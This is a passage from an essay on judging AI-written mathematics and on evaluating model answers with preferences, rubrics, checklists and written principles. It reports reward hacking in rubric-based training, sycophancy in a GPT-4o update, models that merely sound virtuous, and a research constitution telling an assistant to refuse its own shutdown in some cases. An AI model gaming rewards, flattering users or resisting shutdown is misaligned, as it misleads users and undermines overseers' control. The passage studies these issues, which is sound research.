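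Finding the rest requires experts, and each expert can judge only a few of the manuscripts. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty in his own field. He found seven relevant, and only one had a formal proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Infobae's later overview, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), collects other verdicts. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten, in Chile, thought the papers he had looked at cited other people's work better. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

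Confident writing doesn't show that a proof is correct. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians gave AI systems ten unpublished research problems in a challenge called First Proof. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that publicly available models confidently produced proofs for all ten, but only two survived expert review. A reader who can't follow such a proof is in the same position as Aristotle's admiring listeners.

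A formal proof removes the need to trust either the writing or the reader. The clearest success in the October release concerns prime numbers. Mathematicians have a formula that estimates how many primes there are below any given number, and the size of its error depends on the location of points called zeros, which lie within a strip. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed by Bernhard Riemann in 1859, says that these zeros all lie on the strip's centre line. OpenAI's model proved a weaker version, the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", by showing that no zeros lie in the outer eighth of the strip on either side. Until then, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a sliver at each edge, which narrowed further along the strip.

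Experts took about two weeks to reach a view. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported on 19 October that number theorists had unpacked the proof, and Infobae's *¿El mayor logro de la IA en matemática?* (2026) reports that they generally agree it is correct. They had help from a person who, as kwnorton notes in *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann*, had edited one version for readability. Alexander Dunn, whose earlier techniques the proof uses, said he believed that version was correct.

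A formal proof shows that a conclusion follows from the definitions and axioms in the code, but someone must still check that the code expresses the intended claim. Suppose a programmer wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, a famous unsolved problem, but accidentally defines "prime" as "odd". The computer will accept a one-line proof, because every even number is 1 plus an odd number. Leech and colleagues wrote four days after the release that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. They were less worried about the quasi-Riemann result, because its formal statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition.

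The code can also prove the right claim by a different argument from the one in the accompanying paper. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, with a paper and a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the two don't correspond, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs. Anyone who studied the paper because a computer had checked the proof would have been reading a different argument, which no computer had checked.

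Even a correct theorem may not be the one that people wanted. In late October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underpins particle physics, exists as a rigorous mathematical object. It described this as part of one of the Millennium Prize problems, which carry $1 million each. Peter Woit of Columbia University replied in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official description of the problem excludes this weak kind of existence proof unless it also establishes further properties of the theory. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, he adds that the physicists who assessed the work mainly checked that the Lean code matched the claims in words. Anyone can read the exclusion, but it takes a specialist to judge whether it applies to OpenAI's proof, and rerunning the code would not help.

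Checking a proof by computer also doesn't explain why the theorem is true. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, written in 17 million lines of Lean, that he had found with the company's model Claude. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its main mathematics library ran the proof through several independent checkers and certified both the statement and the proof a day later. But there was no ordinary paper to read, and most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* quotes Terence Tao, who had said in March that mathematicians prize such problems partly because they expect a solution to require a new type of mathematics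 or a new connection. People will have to study this proof to find out whether it contains either.

Mathematicians were much quicker to judge whether the October results mattered. On seeing the quasi-Riemann claim, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that it would earn a human "an instant Fields Medal", the best-known prize in mathematics (The Straits Times, *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release*, 2026). He had no written criteria for importance, but he and his colleagues could give reasons. Maksym Radziwiłł told Quanta Magazine that most consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from the weaker one. Other number theorists can check this claim, so their admiration rests on more than taste. When a result has few known consequences, they have fewer reasons to cite. Leech and colleagues mention that the release covers 90 of the "top 500"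 open problems in mathematics, but AI systems drew up that list, so it can't show that mathematicians care about those problems.

People can also overlook a result's importance. In December, New Scientist reported that a proof from OpenAI's model settled a harder problem in theoretical computer science than the one the model had been given. Fraza's summary of the story, *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу*, says that outside researchers, including Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University, noticed this only after publication. The formal check had confirmed the argument but had not shown what else it implied.

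The people who reacted to the October release chose which manuscripts to open and knew that an AI had written them. If the same work had appeared under a colleague's name, Bauerschmidt might have disliked the prose less, and others might have been less excited by the theorem. Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve, because readers have seen only the successes. A fairer test of the writing would be to mix some of the manuscripts with recent human papers on similar problems, edit them all into one format, and ask specialists which they would want to read to the end.

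## Preferences compared with written principles and checklists

In comparisons since 2022, written standards have been better than overall judgement for catching particular faults, but worse for noticing faults that nobody thought to list. Before OpenAI launched its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, some of its testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery that could have backed up their impression and justified a delay.

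### Asking about one rule at a time

Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, trained Sparrow, a chatbot from the AI company DeepMind that could search the web before answering. In one task, raters picked the best of several possible replies. In another, each rater received one of Sparrow's 23 rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice", tried to make the chatbot break it, and then said whether it had. The researchers trained one reward model on the preferences and another on the rule judgements.

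When the chatbot Sparrow was rewarded for preference alone, raters liked its replies much more than the original model's, but it also broke more rules. Adding the rule judgements and practice on hostile questions reduced the violations, and raters still preferred its replies to the original model's. When people tried to make the finished Sparrow break a rule, it did so in 8 per cent of conversations.

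A few rules, including those against stereotypes, insults and medical advice, showed no improvement. The researchers had collected less data on these rules to protect the raters' well-being. They also suspect that many of the people who chose between replies had never worked with the rules, and so unknowingly picked replies that broke them.

In a separate test, Glaese and colleagues compared the specific rules about harm with one general rule against harmful statements. Participants held 1,078 conversations with the chatbot, and other raters judged the conversations by both standards. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), the raters' agreement was 0.53 on whether the chatbot had broken any specific rule and 0.37 on whether it had broken the general one.

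The specific rules also made the judgements easier for a model to learn. Given one conversation that broke a rule and one that didn't, a classifier that considered each rule separately ranked them correctly about 85 per cent of the time. A classifier that learned only whether a conversation broke any rule was right 77 per cent of the time. With half the data, the figures were 81 and 69 per cent. But the test counted a conversation as harmful only if it broke one of the rules, so it didn't measure which method is better at finding other harms.

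The general rule did turn up other harms. In at least 19 of 566 conversations where people tried to provoke any kind of harm, the chatbot did something bad that no specific rule covered, such as spreading certain kinds of misinformation. But these people seldom asked for financial advice, although their instructions listed it as an example. People can use a list to find faults they would otherwise overlook, and they can report faults missing from the list if they are also asked an open question.

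Neither method catches a fault that appears only across many answers. A chatbot that rarely mentions women when people ask about notable scientists may never give an answer that breaks a rule or that a rater would mark down. On some tests of stereotyping, Sparrow's bias increased during training.

### One principle or many

In Constitutional AI, a model compares outputs using written principles, so a researcher can change the principles and keep everything else the same. Kundu, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic tested two sets of principles this way in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023). One set had four principles targeting each of five worrying traits, including stated desires for power and for self-preservation. The other set had only what the researchers describe as a single principle, to choose what is best for humanity. They worded it in nine ways and gave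 the model one wording at random for each comparison.

"Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI" compares reward models trained on an AI's choices under specific principles with one trained on its choices under a general principle about the good of humanity. The specific principles worked slightly better on questions about the traits they covered. The general principle came close on several traits but did poorly on whether an AI should insist on an identity of its own, which is less obviously connected to the good of humanity. On that trait, the reward model chose the harmless answer only about 60 per cent of the time. Surprisingly, the general principle produced a reward model that recognised ordinary harmful answers better than one trained on human preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness.

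The general principle worked well on the traits only with the largest model, which had 175 billion parameters. A small model presumably can't connect "what is best for humanity" with a remark about wanting to stay switched on unless a specific principle states the connection.

Kundu and colleagues then trained chatbots with these reward models. When they combined the general principle with human judgements of helpfulness, people found the chatbot nearly as harmless as one trained on more detailed principles about harm. Without those human judgements, the chatbot became evasive and told users to consult an expert. Even with a written principle, the researchers still had to decide whether evasive answers counted as harmless. The evasive chatbot ranked first on a score that counted them as harmless, but did worse when the researchers told raters to penalise them.

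Two of the nine wordings ask which answer an imagined person would prefer. One describes "someone who deeply loves humanity and has humanity's best interests at heart". This resembles Zagzebski's definition of a right act, which also appeals to the judgement of an admirable person. But Zagzebski's exemplars are mostly real people, so we can discover surprising things about them, as happened with Jean Vanier. The imagined person has only the qualities that the AI model gives her. If the model's training text mostly portrays loving people as never refusing anyone, the model may judge that she would prefer indulgent answers.

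Kundu and colleagues call this "a potentially huge problem", because the model's idea of what is good for humanity will depend on culture, language and era. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal commentary, adds that the resulting bias may be hard to detect before the model's release. A developer who uses such a principle writes down a standard without defining goodness. She chooses whose judgement the model should imagine and leaves the model to work out what that person values.

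### Rubrics written for each question

Rubrics can be much more specific, because people can write a separate one for each question. OpenAI's HealthBench test contains 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion carries positive or negative points and a reviewer records whether the answer met it. An answer about chest pain might gain points for telling the user to call an ambulance and lose points for suggesting an antacid first.

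In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used about 3,500 of these conversations to train a small language model and 1,000 others to test it. An AI judge scored the model's answers during training, and the researchers varied the information they gave the judge.

| What the AI judge used during training | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Its overall impression | 23.9% |
| Its overall impression, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
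| A rubric that an AI wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| The physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| A rubric that an AI wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The best rubric raised the score by 12 points over an unaided impression, and showing the judge a good answer without any rubric raised it by nearly 8. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric did significantly better than the good answer alone, though the difference in the table is only 0.3 points. A single good answer helped the judge about as much as a list of criteria written without such an answer.

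HealthBench scores answers by rubric, which favours a model trained to satisfy rubrics. On a multiple-choice science test, which is a more independent check, training with rubrics had an advantage of at most 7 per cent, in relative terms, over training with an AI's unaided overall impression. Because that impression came from an AI, the comparison doesn't show that rubrics do better than human preferences.

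Two other results suggest how to use a rubric. Rubrics written for each question did better than a single list used for every question, with items such as concision and correct information. The single list was the closest of these methods to the one standard that Socrates wanted, but it left out what particular questions required. The judge also did best when it read the rubric and then gave one overall score. Adding up the items with fixed weights was slightly less effective, although formulas usually do better than impressions in hiring. The researchers had chosen the weights by hand, while the judge could adjust the weight of each item for each answer.

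Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, turned each user's instruction into a list of yes-or-no questions. Their starting model scored 78.1 per cent on a test of how many of an instruction's requirements a model meets. Training it on an AI judge's overall scores lowered this to 76.1, while training it on the same judge's answers to the checklist, with programs to verify some items, raised it to 84.1. Training with the better of two existing reward models gave 83.5.

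Checklists were the only method that improved the model on all five tests, but one of the reward models did much better than checklists on a test of general conversation, so the paper's title is too strong. Checklists seem to have the clearest advantage when the user has stated several requirements, because those requirements already make up most of a checklist.

### Three answers scored both ways

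An invented example based on the grieving mother's question shows what each method misses. Suppose a developer has three answers. The first is the short plan, with its advice to use the word "died". The second is the same plan with an added sentence citing a nonexistent study of 400 bereaved children. The third is a guide in twelve sections that begins by defining bereavement. It is accurate and complete, but has no kind words for a woman whose father died on Tuesday. An expert scores each answer with a five-item rubric, and 100 raters each pick their favourite.

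| Rubric item | Points | Short plan | Plan with invented study | Twelve-section guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises her to say "died" | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests a quiet place | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Warns that he will ask again | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prepares her for "Will you die too?" | 2 | No | No | Yes |
| Contains no false claims | 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Rubric score** | **10** | **8** | **6** | **10** |
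| **Raters who like it best** | | **35** | **50** | **15** |

Half of the raters choose the answer with the invented study because it sounds well supported and they have no reason to look the study up. The expert using the rubric ranks this answer last, provided that they check the study. Unlike the raters' choices, the rubric also shows the developer that the short plan needs a sentence about what to say if the boy asks whether his mother will die.

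But the guide gets full marks on the rubric, even though most of the raters can see it is wrong for this reader. The developer could add items for brevity and kindness. She would probably think of them only after reading the guide, though, and anyone scoring kindness would have to recognise it without a definition.

The points also imply trade-offs that the developer may not have intended. If the answer with the invented study also prepared the mother for "Will you die too?", it would score 8, the same as the honest short plan. A developer who thinks good advice can never make up for invented evidence would have to make honesty a condition of passing rather than one of five scored items.

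### Higher rubric scores and worse answers

When a checklist leaves out a quality such as brevity, training on it can teach a model to neglect that quality. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical questions, using a separate rubric for each question and a fairly reliable AI judge. Three leading AI models then compared its answers with those it gave before training. They preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4 per cent when they judged overall quality without them.

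On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers gained about 1.1 points for completeness but lost 0.9 for factual correctness, 1.1 for relevance and 2.9 for conciseness. They had become much longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

This may be because about 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact or a warning, while less than 9 per cent depended on avoiding a fault. During training, the model's answers went from including 28 per cent of the required items to 43 per cent, but became slightly worse at avoiding faults. A rubric writer can fairly easily list what a good answer about chest pain should mention, but not every way an answer might mislead. The physicians' rubrics in HealthBench are less lopsided, but still give about three-quarters of their weight to what an answer should include.

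A poor judge adds a second problem by giving credit for rubric items that the answers haven't met. When Mahmoud and colleagues used a cheaper AI judge, it did this more as training went on. At each stage, they checked the items that had just begun to earn credit. On medical questions, three leading models unanimously rejected 39 per cent of these items at first and 65 per cent by the end. With a better judge, the figure stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. The cheaper judge often gave credit when an answer met only half of a two-part item or only implied a required point. A better judge therefore reduces this kind of error, but it doesn't add criteria that the rubric's author left out.

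All the judges in this experiment were AI models, and people may not share their preference for short answers. Human raters have often preferred longer answers, so patients might have liked the trained model more than these judges did. The fall in factual correctness is harder to attribute to the judges' preferences. The researchers trained each version only once and didn't test whether adding more penalties to the rubrics would have prevented the decline.

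### Learning a character from examples

A developer who can't list every fault could instead train a model on examples of good conduct and hope that it learns the character behind them. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, tested whether this happens. They began with a small model that gave unsafe answers to more than 90 per cent of harmful requests. They then trained versions of it on examples that expressed one of four outlooks:

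- The consequentialist judges acts by their results.
- The deontologist follows duties whatever the results.
- The virtuous agent follows principles from Aristotle's *Ethics*.
- The subordinate carries out other people's aims, following Aristotle's account of a natural slave.

Each version learned from 1,000 examples, half showing ordinary helpfulness and half showing responses to harmful requests. In some versions, the harmful requests all involved harassment or all involved illegal acts. These narrow examples still made the models safer on a test that also covered weapons, cybercrime and misinformation. Even the least successful narrow version gave harmful answers about 56 percentage points less often than the original model.

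To check whether the models had only learned to refuse, the researchers asked them whether they would endorse 360 statements typical of different ethical outlooks. Consequentialist examples made a model agree more with utilitarian statements and less with statements about absolute duties, and deontological examples did the reverse. The models had therefore learned something more distinctive than refusal. The result for virtue is less informative, because the original model already tended to agree with statements about virtue, and the broadly trained subordinate model hedged too much to give a clear result.

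This is some evidence that a model trained on tactful answers could learn tact and not just the wording of those answers. But agreeing with a statement about honesty is much easier than telling a best man to cut his favourite story, and Del Pinal and colleagues used only one small model and two narrow topics. Virtue was the safest outlook when the training examples covered many kinds of harm, but consequentialism was safest when they covered only harassment. A developer who tests a model only on the kinds of cases it was trained on may therefore choose the wrong examples.

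A larger AI model wrote the experiment's examples by criticising and revising harmful answers according to a written constitution for each outlook. The examples therefore depended on stated principles, so the experiment doesn't show that people can pick good examples by admiration.

### Virtue as a target

The essay *Aligning to Virtues* argues that developers should aim for virtues such as integrity and kindness. According to the essay, an AI that pursues a fixed goal has a reason to gain power, and an obedient one will help a user harm other people. Fixed rules tend to be too strict in some situations and too loose in others. Someone who only follows a rule against lying may still mislead people with true statements, whereas an honest person tries to make sure that others understand. *Aligning to Virtues* concedes that virtues give an AI more freedom in its decisions, which makes it harder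 to tell whether training has worked.

It also claims that people agree more about virtues than about most other values. Commenters reply that people agree on the words but disagree about how to apply them. One asks whom an AI should be kind to and what it owes a duty to.

The constitution that Del Pinal and colleagues wrote for their virtuous agent shows the difficulty. It tells the assistant to be truthful and fair, which few people would dispute. It also says that the assistant's ultimate good is its own excellent activity, and that it should refuse to will its own shutdown when someone demands this to humiliate it. Many people who want a virtuous assistant would object to that. Another article of the constitution requires help that is "neither excessive nor deficient". This is Aristotle's idea of the right amount, and applying it still requires recognising how much help a particular person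 needs.

One commenter calls the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 "very much a virtue ethics document". To the extent that this is right, whoever judges an answer still has to see what honesty and care require in that case, even if the company has explained at length why they matter.

Training also needs a signal, usually a score. If a reward model scores how virtuous each answer seems, that score is another proxy, and the model may learn only to sound virtuous. For example, it might begin with "I want to be completely honest with you" and then tell a best man that his unfunny speech is hilarious.

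A defender could answer that virtue includes a person's motives, so a model that only sounds virtuous has missed the target. On this view, the score guides the model towards virtue without defining it, as a parent's praise guides a child. This is a fair account of what success would mean, but it doesn't help the developer detect failure, because an honest model and one that only sounds honest can give the same answer and receive the same score.

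The defender might add that pretending is harder than being sincere, because a pretender has to work out both what a good person would do and when it is safe to do something else. On this view, training across many situations should favour real virtue as the simpler solution. The argument gives some reason to doubt that training would produce an elaborate deception, but much less reason to doubt that it would produce a habit of sounding caring, which needs no hidden plan and which a model could pick up as easily as a habit of writing long answers. To distinguish that habit from real virtue, a developer needs cases in which the answer that sounds good is not the one that does good, such as when a user would be delighted by bad advice.

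### How each method depends on the other

The most successful rubrics in these studies drew on examples of good or bad answers, or on the judgement of people who could recognise them. Physicians wrote the criteria in HealthBench, and the best AI-written rubrics were based on reference answers. Viswanathan and colleagues found that checklists improved when the AI writing them was first shown several answers of varying quality and listed how they could fail. On a sample of 50 instructions, the researchers preferred these checklists 56 per cent of the time and checklists written from the instruction alone 38 per cent of the time.

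The researchers also had to correct the checklists, because in early experiments training sometimes led a model to describe the answer it would give instead of giving it. They added a requirement to every list that the answer address the request directly, leave out irrelevant material and suit the context. Judging whether an answer suits its context is close to making the overall judgement that checklists were meant to replace.

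Other researchers combine the two methods. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains one model to write rubrics and another to apply them, and rewards both when the resulting choice matches a recorded preference. A rubric then counts as good if it leads to the recorded preference, so it can reproduce the raters' mistakes, as can criteria recovered from existing ratings. *Open Rubric System* (2026) has an AI compare answers in pairs, using criteria that it adapts to each pair while following a more general written standard.

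Written guidance seems to help most when judges know less. Experienced judges of schoolwork did about as well without written criteria. In Gunjal and colleagues' tests, rubrics helped AI judges of every size prefer an answer that practitioners had approved over an altered version of it, and they helped the smallest judges most. Sparrow's raters might also have benefited from guidance, since they may not have known that the replies they liked were breaking rules.

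A developer can use both methods to find the weaknesses of each. She could first ask raters which answers they prefer overall, so that a rubric doesn't influence them, and then have someone score the same answers with the rubric. When the preferences and scores disagree, she should read the answers. If raters like an answer with a low score, they may have missed an invented study, or the rubric may be penalising something harmless. If they dislike an answer with full marks, as with the twelve-section guide, the rubric probably needs another item.
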